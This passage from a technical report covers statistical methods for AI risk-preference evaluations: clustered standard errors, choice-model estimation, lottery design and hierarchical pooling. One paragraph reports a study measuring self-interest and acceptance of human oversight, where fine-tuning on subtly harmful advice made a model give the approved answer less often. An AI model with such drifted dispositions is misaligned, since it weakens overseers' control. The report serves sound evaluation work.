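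Software can generate thousands of versions of a lottery at almost no cost, which suggests running each one only once. But lotteries that differ only in their numbers may not be independent scenarios, as Qiu's maths problems from 10 templates showed. In that case, the template replaces the scenario in the formulas, and c_s is the cost of writing a new template.

### Sources of correlation in risk tests

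Episodes can be correlated because they share a lottery, wording, option order or anything else that affects the choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it saw stated probabilities or a list of past outcomes. They asked each version ten times. Option order and gain or loss framing strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models.

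To check this result, they simulated new answers from the observed choice frequencies. This accounts for randomness between repeats but not for the uncertainty from using only three pairs of gambles, and they say a fuller study would need many more decision problems.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows that an effect estimated precisely in one scenario can reverse in a close variant. The study presented a choice between a certain and a risky option to a model called Jev, which also returned a probability for each option. When the certain option came first, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 32.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 32.0 to 33.0. In an edited version of the same scenario, describing the outcomes as losses lowered that probability by 14.2 points.

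Framing also affects how some models choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models across eight framings and found that some shifted by more than 20 points while others barely moved.

If all scenarios share one wording, adding scenarios does not remove its influence. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides each component of variance by the number of levels the test averages over. With S scenarios, each run m times in each of V wordings, the variance of the overall rate is

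σ²_scenario/S + σ²_wording/V + σ²_interaction/(SV) + σ²_run/(SVm).

Suppose the rate of risky choices varies across wordings of the instructions with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test with one wording then has a standard error of at least 10 points, even with thousands of lotteries. Using four wordings reduces the error due to wording to 5 points. Evaluators can also write separate rewordings for each scenario, so the effects of wording average out across scenarios. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses this nested design to separate the variance due to items, rewordings and runs.

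Wording matters less for some tests than for others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing attributed 72.2% of the variance of the average score to differences between questions within a subject and only 2.7% to prompt wording. On a safety benchmark graded by three language models, the choice of grader was the largest source of variance, at 43.8%. A risk test that uses a model to judge whether an agent's action was dangerous could have the same problem, because the grader affects every episode.

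Lotteries can also have similar stakes, which matters because Mikaelson and colleagues' models became more cautious as payoffs rose. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) cites a 2002 study by Holt and Laury in which larger payoffs made people more risk-averse when the money was real but not when it was hypothetical. The 2026 paper leaves open whether a language model experiences such a task as hypothetical or real.

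Successive decisions in one long game are correlated because each can depend on earlier wins, losses and remaining money. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring decisions and halves with every further step, 50 decisions give about as much information as 17 independent ones. But a system may settle on a bold or cautious strategy at the start and keep to it. The correlation then does not fade with distance, and the design effect applies with each game treated as one cluster of related decisions. Computing one rate per game and treating the games as the independent units works in both cases.

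Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied this principle to tests of self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Each test had 30 basic questions with six paraphrases of each, and Kaplan computed intervals by resampling questions together with their paraphrases. For a model that gave the approved answer about 95% of the time, the self-interest test could detect changes of about 3 points with 80% power. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 basic questions.

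### Miller's recommendations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, brought several of these methods to language model evaluation. The first is the clustered standard error, which evaluators can compute without estimating ρ. Let s_ic be 1 if episode i in cluster c was risky and 0 if it was safe, and let s̄ be the overall rate. Then

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c [Σ_i (s_ic − s̄)]².

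The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If the episodes in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations largely cancel. If they all go the same way, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. When the clusters are equal in size, the formula depends only on the cluster rates s̄_c:

SE = √[Σ_c (s̄_c − s̄)²]/S.

With 20 scenarios, the evaluator computes 20 rates and gets the standard error from how much they differ.

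Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage of text. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as roughly 700 independent questions would.

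Miller's second recommendation is to sample several answers to each question, which reduces the variance within questions. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. With that spread, no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

For models that answer without reasoning first, evaluators can reach this limit with a single query by using the probability the model assigns to the risky option's token as the score. This score can also reveal tendencies that don't show up in sampled choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the loss frame raised the returned probability of the risky option by 34 points on average, although the model chose that option in at most 6% of runs.

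The method does not suit a model that reasons before it answers, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it writes in that run. Switching the reasoning off can change the disposition being measured. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and tested the model for self-interest. Compared with the same model trained only on correct advice, it gave the approved answer about 1 percentage point less often with reasoning on and 30 points less often with reasoning off.

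Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent. Suppose that at temperature 1, the probability of a risky choice is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely option, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the variance within scenarios but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ rises from one third to 1. The average can also shift. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, the rate of risky choices rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0.

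Repeats are more useful in paired comparisons, where much of the variance between scenarios cancels out. *Who Gets Named* therefore does not apply the design effect to comparisons between models that answered the same prompts, where it would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions.

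In Miller's example with 198 questions, evenly spread probabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points because the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance of the difference between the models' true question scores.

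### Where clustered standard errors fail

The clustered standard error works well for benchmarks with hundreds of clusters, but a risk test may have only 20 scenarios, or three. Bowyer and colleagues tested small numbers by simulation. They drew an overall rate θ from a uniform distribution and a concentration d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, then gave each cluster its own rate:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

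A small d spreads the cluster rates far apart. In this model, ρ = 1/(1 + d). Its average is about 0.6, which is within the range measured for programming problems and agents. Each dataset had 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions.

Intervals that ignored the clusters had coverage far below nominal. Clustered standard errors improved coverage, but it was still too low when there were few clusters, partly because a few cluster rates give a poor estimate of how much such rates vary. Even if the rates were normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side would contain the true mean only about 60% of the time with two clusters, 87% with six and 93% with 20. Real cluster rates are often 0 or 100%, which lowers coverage further. For example, if a system chooses the safe option in every run of both scenarios, the standard error is zero.

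Only a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters had the right coverage at every size. It treats the number of risky choices in each cluster as beta-binomial, which means that the underlying rate varies between clusters according to a Beta distribution. The computation draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, then resamples them in proportion to how probable each pair makes the observed counts. The credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled θ values. Because d varies too, the interval reflects uncertainty about the correlation.

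The true values came from the method's own prior, as in Bowyer and colleagues' test with independent episodes. With mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally at least as high as that of intervals based on the central limit theorem.

With many clusters, simpler methods are adequate. In simulations with 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues got about 95% coverage by resampling whole problems and then runs within each problem. More complicated designs need a model with a separate term for each source of variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one such random-effects model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas as special cases. Hierarchical Bayesian models extend the same idea to tests with few scenarios per task family.

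## Inferring a risk parameter from choices

A system may accept an offer once and refuse it the next time, so to estimate a risk parameter such as α, the evaluator needs a model that assigns a probability to each choice. If systems chose with perfect consistency, a few well-placed offers would be enough.

### From utilities to a likelihood

Take again the choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100. Under CARA with α = 0.01, the sure money has a utility of 0.330 and the flip an expected utility of 0.316. Let D be the flip's expected utility minus the utility of the sure money, here −0.0136. The softmax rule turns this difference into a probability:

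P(gamble) = 1/[1 + exp(−κD)].

κ is the choice sensitivity. At κ = 0 the system picks at random. At κ = 50 it takes the flip 34% of the time, and at κ = 500 about 0.1% of the time. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to the exponential of κ times its expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that researchers in psychology, economics and statistical physics each arrived at this formula independently.

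The likelihood of a set of choices is the product of their probabilities. Suppose a system chooses the coin flip over a sure $30 but takes a sure $40 over the coin flip. With κ = 50, the likelihoods of these choices under three values of α are as follows.

| α | Probability of gambling against $30 | Probability of taking $40 | Likelihood of both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 94.6% | 31.6% | 0.30 |
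| 0.01 | 94.5% | 66.4% | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 28.0% | 99.7% | 0.28 |

If these were the only possible values and the prior gave them equal weight, their posterior probabilities would be 25%, 52% and 23%. In practice κ is unknown too, so software does the same calculation for thousands of combinations of α and κ. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the choices are independent once α and κ are fixed, which may not be true if the questions share wording.

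### How much information one choice carries

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on a parameter. For one choice, let y be 1 if the system gambles and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of gambling. The log-likelihood is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Under the softmax rule its derivative with respect to α is (y − p)κD′, where D′ is the rate at which D changes with α. The Fisher information is the average of this derivative squared. Since y − p has variance p(1 − p), the result is

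I(α) = κ² p(1 − p)(D′)².

Information adds up over independent choices, and the standard error of α is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

The factor p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter when the system is equally likely to pick either option, and it is almost zero when the system nearly always picks the same one. The table shows the effect for a system with α = 0.01 and κ = 50 that chooses between a sure amount and the $100 coin flip.

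| Sure amount | Probability of gambling | Choices needed to match one choice at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 99.998% | about 11,000 |
| $30 | 94.5% | 21 |
| $40 | 33.6% | 1 |
| $45 | 9.0% | 1.8 |
| $70 | 0.009% | about 690 |

If κ were known, 24 choices at $40 would give a 95% interval of about ±0.002 around α. Twenty-four choices at $10 would give almost no information, because nearly any plausible system would take the coin flip.

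### How curvature and choice sensitivity trade off

When κ is unknown, no number of repeats of a single offer can determine α. The repeats yield only the rate of gambling, and many pairs of α and κ produce the same rate. A system with α = 0.01 and κ = 50 takes the flip over $40 in 34% of episodes, and so does a system with α = 0.02 and κ = 5.75. The second system has a more sharply curved utility function but chooses much less consistently.

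A second offer can separate the two parameters, but its position matters. The information about α that remains after estimating κ from the same data is

I_αα − I_ακ²/I_κκ,

where I_αα is the information about α when κ is known, I_κκ is the sum of p(1 − p)D² over the choices, and I_ακ is the sum of κp(1 − p)DD′. For the same system, whose certainty equivalent for the flip is about $38, offers of $30 and $40 retain 94% of the information about α. Offers of $40 and $45 retain only 21%, and a third as much in absolute terms.

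The difference arises because $30 and $40 lie on opposite sides of $38. A more risk-averse system would gamble less against both, while a more consistent one would gamble more against $30 and less against $40. With $40 and $45, greater risk aversion and greater consistency both lead to less gambling, so the evaluator can hardly tell them apart.

Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, show the same problem in a published set of lotteries. They use power utility, u(x) = x^r, which is common in research on people. An exponent r below 1 means risk aversion, and one above 1 means risk seeking. The first choice is between

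- a 37% chance of 18 and otherwise 41, and
- a 2% chance of 8 and otherwise 56.

The second is between

- a 76% chance of 27 and otherwise 47, and
- a 12% chance of 29 and otherwise 45.

A risk-averse agent with r = 0.8 and κ = 0.12 picks the latter option 74% of the time in the first choice and 63% of the time in the second. A risk-seeking agent with r = 1.2 and κ = 0.0188 picks it at the same rates, to the nearest percentage point.

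Telling these two agents apart with 80% power would take more than 20,000 repeats of each choice. In both choices, one option is clearly better on average, so they mostly measure consistency. A choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing would take only about 70 repeats, because the first agent would gamble 41% of the time and the second 58%.

The same κ also implies different levels of consistency at different levels of risk aversion, because κ multiplies a utility difference whose size depends on the curvature of the utility function. In another example from Olschewski and colleagues, two agents with κ = 1 face a lottery with an even chance of 80 or 20. When the sure amount is 2 below the agent's own certainty equivalent, the risk-averse agent picks the lottery 68% of the time and the risk-seeking agent picks it 99% of the time.

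This dependence can even make the more risk-averse of two systems gamble more often. With κ = 50, a system with α = 0.05 that chooses between a sure $40 and an even chance of $20 or $80 gambles about 5% of the time. A far more risk-averse system, with α = 0.2, gambles 39% of the time, because at that α all three amounts have utilities close to 1 and the two options have nearly equal expected utilities. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves that such reversals occur for some pairs of lotteries in every model that adds noise to utility differences, whatever the noise distribution. Estimating risk aversion and noise together does not remove the problem.

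One remedy is to compare certainty equivalents and measure κ per dollar. In this example the certainty equivalents are about $33 for α = 0.05 and $23 for α = 0.2, so the more risk-averse system now gambles less often. Olschewski and colleagues tested this approach and three other ways of standardising the scale. All four greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates and made the estimate of κ more accurate, but none improved the estimate of r. An evaluator who has informative lotteries and only wants the risk parameter can therefore leave the scale as it is.

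Another option is a mean–variance model, which ranks lotteries by their average payoff minus a penalty for variance. Olschewski and colleagues note that its two parameters are less correlated. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fitted a risk-aversion parameter together with a scale parameter and found that a quadratic utility function, which depends only on mean and variance, approximated the choices well. All the models it tested were risk-averse to some degree, and Gemma 2 (9B) required more extra return for added risk than Qwen 3 (14B).

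### Systems that almost never deviate

Noise makes estimation harder, but the softmax model is also hard to estimate when choices contain no noise. Suppose a system always takes the coin flip over $30 and always takes $40 over the flip. Any α between 0.0082 and 0.018 fits these choices almost perfectly if κ is large enough. The likelihood keeps rising as κ grows, so κ has no best estimate, and α cannot be narrowed down any further within that range.

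In a Bayesian analysis, the prior then determines where in the range the estimate falls. Ge and colleagues restricted every parameter in their prospect-theory models to between 0.01 and 1,000 to avoid pathological fits. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* treats a loss-aversion estimate as uninterpretable if the fitted model correctly predicts at least 98% of choices, even though the software returns an estimate and an interval. In its second study, Kimi K2.5 in the memory condition was the only combination of model and condition that passed this check.

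The evaluator can drop the softmax model for such a system, report the range of α directly, and narrow it with offers between $30 and $40. If the system switches between $37 and $38, its α is between about 0.0100 and 0.0109. A later section covers how to choose each offer based on the previous answers.

### Identifiable in principle, estimable in practice

A parameter is identifiable if different values always predict different choice probabilities, so that unlimited data would reveal the true value. It is estimable in practice if a realistic number of choices gives a usefully narrow interval. In *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, Spektor and Kellen (2018) call a model "sloppy" if its parameters are identifiable but can partly compensate for one another. Their examples include prospect theory, a model of human choice that treats gains and losses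 differently. It has one parameter for loss aversion and another for how quickly additional losses stop mattering. Raising either can have nearly the same effect on choices, and researchers often set the second equal to its counterpart for gains.

Helzner measured the gap between the two concepts by simulation. Simulated agents chose among options with three possible consequences, and Helzner's model had to recover the parameters that generated their choices. In some problems, which Helzner calls uncertain choices, the model was not given the probabilities the agent assigned to the consequences, so it had to estimate the agent's beliefs, utilities and choice sensitivity together. In others, called risky choices, the options were lotteries with stated probabilities, so the model did not have to estimate beliefs.

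The utility scale ran from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best, which left only the utility of the middle one to estimate. Helzner proved that choices among sufficiently varied lotteries identify this utility, and checked that the 15 lotteries in the study were varied enough. In each of 100 rounds, the study drew new true parameters and fitted the model to four datasets:

- 25 uncertain choices
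- 50 uncertain choices
- 25 uncertain and 25 risky choices
- 50 uncertain and 50 risky choices, 100 in total

Doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in choice sensitivity by 27.1%, with a 90% interval from 15.0% to 38.5%. That is close to the 29% expected if error falls with the square root of the sample size. Replacing half of the 50 uncertain choices with risky ones did not reduce the error in sensitivity, which was 8.1% larger, with an interval from 6.8% smaller to 22.0% larger. It narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% and left the error in the utilities practically unchanged. Helzner reports no separate comparison for the set of 100. The comparison between choice types assumes that an agent is equally sensitive in both types, which the study did not test.

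So the lotteries made the utilities identifiable, but the choices still carried too little information to estimate them well. For the utility of the middle consequence, D′ is the difference between two options in the probability of that consequence, which cannot exceed 1. The Fisher information from one choice is therefore at most κ²/4. Helzner's simulated agents had a median sensitivity of 1. At that sensitivity, 25 choices provide at most 6.25 units of information, which gives a standard error of at least 0.4. This is larger than 0.29, the standard deviation of a uniform prior over the utility's range of 0 to 1.

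Better lotteries would make the estimate more precise if the agents were more consistent. Helzner suggests a choice between the middle consequence for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, but leaves testing this to future work. This design gives D′ its maximum value of 1. With κ = 10 and an agent close to indifference, 25 such choices would give a standard error of about 0.04. With κ = 1, the standard error would still be 0.4 or more, and Helzner notes that low sensitivity limits how much a better design can help.

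An evaluator could easily miss this weakness because Helzner's model passed simulation-based calibration for the utilities and beliefs as well as for sensitivity. That check tests whether intervals have the right coverage, which they can have even when they are too wide to use.

### Helzner's application to two language models

Helzner then applied the method to real choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test whether raising the sampling temperature lowers a model's choice sensitivity. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, but their age hardly matters here because Helzner uses them to illustrate the method.

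Each model did two tasks. In one, it chose among insurance claims, and the consequence was how many of two investigators agreed that the chosen claim warranted investigation. In the other, it chose among gambles on urns that paid $0 to $3, and the contents of some urns were partly unknown. Each task had a pool of 30 items, and each problem offered two to four of them. At each temperature, a model made about 300 choices per task, from roughly 100 problems that were each shown with the options in three different orders. With five temperatures, two models and two tasks, this came to about 6,000 choices.

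The AI models first wrote an assessment of each item. Other software converted these texts into numbers, which the statistical model used to infer beliefs. The estimated sensitivity therefore describes the whole procedure, including the written assessments. It does not measure risk aversion, and the shape of the utility function remained poorly determined, as in the simulations.

The table gives the estimated change in sensitivity per unit of temperature.

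| Model and task | Slope | 90% credible interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

On the urn task, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Even with 300 choices, the 90% interval for the estimate at temperature 0 ran from 74 to 167. Claude's estimates on the insurance task (71, 53, 73, 71 and 55) showed no clear trend. Three alternative priors for the sensitivity left all four conclusions unchanged.

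The result for Claude does not rule out an effect of temperature. Helzner calculated the minimum detectable effect for the insurance task, defined as the smallest slope that would give a posterior probability of decline above 95%. It was about 36 units of sensitivity per unit of temperature, 12 times the observed slope of 2.9. A slope of 36 would roughly halve Claude's sensitivity between temperatures 0 and 1. Even GPT-4o's slope on the same task was below this threshold, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's in Claude. The posterior probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's was only 82%.

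The threshold is also lenient. A true slope of 36 would pass the 95% mark only about half the time, because estimates vary around the true value. The usual standard of 80% power requires a true slope of about 55, by the normal approximation. Detecting a slope as large as GPT-4o's 24.6 with that power would take roughly 1,500 choices per temperature instead of 300, if precision improves with the square root of the number of choices. Some of those choices would have to involve new claims to support a conclusion about claims in general.

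### Choosing lotteries that separate parameter values

Sample sizes are more limited in research on people than in research on AI systems, so psychologists have studied closely which lotteries are worth asking about. According to Olschewski and colleagues, some studies estimate a person's utility function from 10 to 20 choices and others from almost 200, although people pick the same option only about 75–85% of the time when they see a pair of lotteries again.

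Olschewski and colleagues used parameter recovery to compare three sets of lotteries. They simulated 60 choices by an agent with known r and κ, estimated both parameters from the choices, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The true r was 0.8 or 1.2, and about 80% of choices matched the agent's utility ranking.

| Set of lotteries | Average error in r | Runs with an error above 0.2 |
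|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs and probabilities | 46% | 72% |
| No option better in every respect, and similar expected values | 21% | 42% |
| Preferred option changes for some r between 0.2 and 2.8 | 12% | 17% |

An error above 0.2 can make a risk-averse agent look risk-seeking or the reverse, which happened in about 35% of runs with random lotteries. The estimates of κ were worse, averaging more than five times the true value with random lotteries and about 40% above it with the best set. These simulations are a best case because the fitted model was the same one that generated the choices.

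An evaluator can easily apply the rule behind the best set to an AI system. If the evaluator considers values of α from 0.001 to 0.05 plausible, they should expect the certainty equivalent of the $100 coin flip to be between about $14 and $49. For sure amounts outside that range, the preferred option is the same for every plausible α, so the evaluator should leave them out, except for a few that check whether the system understands the task.

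Simpler rules of thumb may not be enough for models with more parameters. Broomell and Bhatia (2014), in *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data*, developed measures of how well a set of lotteries discriminates between parameter values. According to Olschewski and colleagues, Broomell and Bhatia found that purpose-built sets did no better than random ones at estimating prospect theory, which adds a parameter for how people weight probabilities. Olschewski and colleagues expect larger estimation errors in prospect theory than in their own two-parameter model.

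A set of lotteries can also work well for one system and badly for another. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, simulated 300 decision-makers who each chose between 200 pairs of lotteries. They varied the curvature exponent and held the other parameters fixed. Estimates clustered around the true exponent when it was 0.8 but scattered widely when it was 0.2, where a small change in the exponent hardly affects the choice probabilities. Using lotteries more sensitive to low exponents improved the estimates at 0.2 and 0.5 but made those at 0.8 slightly worse. An evaluator who tests both cautious and bold systems with one fixed set should therefore simulate how well it recovers exponents at both ends of the range.

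Some common formats are unsuitable for estimating certain parameters. Researchers often measure loss aversion by asking people to accept or reject 50/50 gambles, such as one between winning $20 and losing $10. Walasek and Stewart state their conclusion about this method in their paper's title, *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*.

Lotteries should also cover a wide range of probabilities. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, collected 24,000 valuations from 800 people. On average, participants valued a 10% chance of winning 30 at 6.33 (expected value 3) and a 90% chance at 20.77 (expected value 27). They would have seemed risk-seeking in a test with only unlikely wins and risk-averse in one with only likely wins. Random errors may explain part of this pattern,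 because on a scale from 0 to 30 they tend to push low valuations up and high ones down. The pattern remained without the 12% of participants who failed checks for careless answers.

Varied lotteries are also better than repeats. Olschewski and colleagues found that 60 different choices gave estimates of both parameters at least as good as those from 15 choices repeated four times each. This held even for κ, although repeating a choice seems the natural way to measure consistency. With their best set, estimating r with an average error of about 5% took 180 choices. Estimating κ, even on a standardised scale, took 300 choices for a 10% error and about 900 for 5%.

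Prior information is a poor substitute for informative lotteries. Spektor and Kellen took parameter distributions estimated from earlier data and used them as priors for new data. Neither a simple version of this method nor a fully Bayesian one reliably improved parameter recovery, but small changes to the experimental design did. They see more promise in hierarchical models when the design is informative but each individual has made only a few choices.

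## Sharing information with hierarchical models

An evaluation usually covers several systems and task families, and each combination may have only a few dozen episodes. Analysing each combination separately therefore gives wide intervals. A hierarchical model estimates all the combinations together, so the results for one system help to estimate the others. How much they help depends on how similar the systems are, which the model also has to estimate from the data.

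### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose a system makes the risky choice in 12 of 20 episodes, or 60%, while the systems in the same evaluation average 30%. With no pooling, the evaluator ignores the other systems and reports 60%. With complete pooling, the evaluator assumes all the systems share one rate and reports 30%. Partial pooling estimates each system's rate from its own data and the other systems' data, weighted by how informative each is.

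The weights follow from Bayes' rule. Let y be the system's observed rate, s the standard error of y, and θ the true rate. If the systems' true rates have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and both distributions are roughly normal, then

y | θ ~ Normal(θ, s²) and θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The posterior density of θ is proportional to the product of the two densities:

exp[−(y − θ)²/2s² − (θ − μ)²/2τ²].

This is a normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where (y − θ)/s² = (θ − μ)/τ². Solving for θ gives

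θ̂ = wy + (1 − w)μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The pull towards μ is called shrinkage, and w is the weight on the system's own data. The posterior standard deviation is s√w, so pooling also narrows the interval.

If τ is 10 percentage points and a model makes 12 risky choices in 20 episodes, s² is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012, so w = 0.01/0.022 = 0.45 and the estimate is about 44%. With 120 risky choices in 200 episodes, s² is a tenth as large, so w rises to 0.89 and the estimate is about 57%.

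| Method | Assumed spread τ | 12 risky in 20 | 120 risky in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | Unlimited | 60% (39–81%) | 60% (53–67%) |
| Partial pooling | 10 points | 44% (29–58%) | 57% (50–63%) |
| Complete pooling | Zero | 30% | 30% |

If other systems' rates of risky choices have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a matching Beta prior is Beta(6, 14). After 12 risky choices in 20 episodes, it becomes Beta(18, 22). The new mean is 45%, halfway between 30% and the observed 60%, so the other systems count for as much as 20 extra episodes. In general, a Beta prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ is worth μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1 episodes. With a mean of 30%, that is 83 episodes if τ is 5 points, but only about 4 if τ is 20 points.

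The standard error s has to reflect the effective number of episodes. If the 200 episodes are 10 runs of each of 20 scenarios with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, they count as only about 54 independent episodes, and the estimate falls from 57% to 51%.

### Lower total error, larger errors for outliers

Shrinkage biases each estimate towards the average but makes it less noisy. For a system with true rate θ, the expected squared error is

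(1 − w)²(θ − μ)² + w²s².

Averaged over all systems, the squared error of the shrunken estimate is ws², compared with s² for the unpooled rate. Pooling therefore cuts the average squared error by 55% in the 20-episode example. *HARP* (2026), which uses the same weight to choose training data for language models, proves that under this model the shrunken estimate never has a larger average squared error than the unshrunken one.

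As *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains, James and Stein proved in 1961 that shrinking three or more independent estimates with equal normal errors lowers their expected total squared error. This holds whatever the true values are, even if they don't come from a distribution, but any individual estimate may get worse.

Pooling makes the estimates for unusual systems worse. If the system's true rate is 60%, repeated 20-episode tests would give a pooled estimate of 44% on average, with a typical error of 17 points, compared with 11 without pooling. With these numbers, pooling increases the expected squared error for any system more than about 18 points from the average, which is about 7% of systems if the true rates are normally distributed. A safety evaluation may be looking for these systems, so the evaluator should report the unpooled rate next to the pooled one.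 A large gap between them is a reason to run more episodes.

In *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of these methods in economics, Hull and Kolesár (2026) recommend shrinkage for decisions repeated over many units, such as identifying the least effective teachers in a school district. To estimate one particular teacher's effect, they recommend an ordinary regression. By the same logic, a regulator screening 50 systems for the most reckless should pool data across systems, while a developer reporting the rate of one named system should lead with that system's own data. Similar systems are also evidence about the named system if nothing marks it as different from them, and a Bayesian could object on those grounds. But a developer's newest system often differs in obvious ways.

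### Estimating the spread between systems

The weight depends on τ, which evaluators rarely know. Empirical Bayes methods estimate μ and τ from the same data and then use them as the prior's mean and standard deviation. Because sampling error adds to the real differences, the variance of the observed rates is roughly τ² plus the average s². Hull and Kolesár illustrate this with test-score effects for 172 combinations of elementary school and grade in North Carolina. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. Subtracting the square of the second from the square of the first gives a τ² of about 0.012. τ is therefore about 0.11, and a typical estimate keeps about 80% of its distance from the average.

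With few systems, this calculation is very imprecise. Suppose the observed rates of five systems, with 20 episodes each, have a standard deviation of 14 points, and sampling error alone would produce 10. The estimate of τ is again about 10 points. But a standard deviation calculated from five values is so uncertain that the 95% interval for τ runs from zero (complete pooling) to almost 40 points (hardly any pooling). Empirical Bayes treats the estimate of 10 as if it were known, so its intervals tend to be too narrow. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model gives τ its own prior and averages over its plausible values.

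The simple weight also assumes that a system's true rate is unrelated to its standard error, an assumption Hull and Kolesár call precision independence. They note that better schools may attract more pupils and so have more precise estimates. In a risk test, the assumption fails if evaluators run extra episodes on systems that already look reckless. Those systems then dominate any average weighted by precision, and the model pulls the estimates for cautious systems, which have few episodes, too far towards risk-taking.

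A prediction based on a group's attributes can be a better target for shrinkage than the overall average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) estimates how well AI systems perform for small groups of people, such as the 6 patients in a test set of 5,000 who were female, Hispanic and over 80. The regression predicts each group's result from the group's attributes, adds terms for combinations of attributes, and penalises large coefficients. In the paper's experiments, it was sometimes more accurate than both James–Stein and empirical Bayes shrinkage.

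In a risk test, the attributes could be the developer, the model's size and whether it reasons before answering. Suppose these attributes predict a rate of 55% for the system that took 12 risks in 20 episodes. With the same τ of 10 points, the estimate becomes 57% instead of 44%, so at this sample size the choice of comparison group matters as much as the system's own data.

### A level for each source of variation

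The example had only two levels, episodes and systems. A full evaluation has episodes within scenarios, scenarios within task families, and task families within systems. Let k_jfi be the number of risky choices that system j makes in m runs of scenario i from task family f. A hierarchical model for these counts is

k_jfi ~ Binomial(m, p_jfi)

logit(p_jfi) ~ Normal(a_jf, σ²_scenario)

a_jf ~ Normal(b_j, σ²_family)

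b_j ~ Normal(μ, σ²_system).

The logit, log[p/(1 − p)], maps rates between 0 and 100% onto the whole number line, so the normal distributions cannot produce rates outside that range. An average rate of 30% is a logit of −0.85. With σ_system = 0.5, systems one standard deviation above and below this average have rates of about 41% and 21%.

In the first line, p_jfi is the system's probability of a risky choice in one scenario. In the second line, these probabilities vary around the system's tendency in that task family, a_jf. The family tendencies vary around the system's general tendency, b_j, in the third line, and the systems' general tendencies vary around their common mean, μ, in the fourth. The evaluator adds priors for μ and the three standard deviations, and software draws thousands of combinations of all the parameters from the joint posterior.

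This structure accounts for correlated repeats without a separate correction, because more runs of the same lottery narrow the posterior for p_jfi but hardly change the posterior for a_jf. Partial pooling also handles uneven data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it because its procedure stops testing some items earlier than others, and describes it as more stable than no pooling or complete pooling, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

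If every system faces the same lotteries, the evaluator should add a term for each lottery and share it across systems. Without these terms, the model treats it as coincidence when every system is more likely to accept a particular lottery, and comparisons between systems lose the precision gained from pairing.

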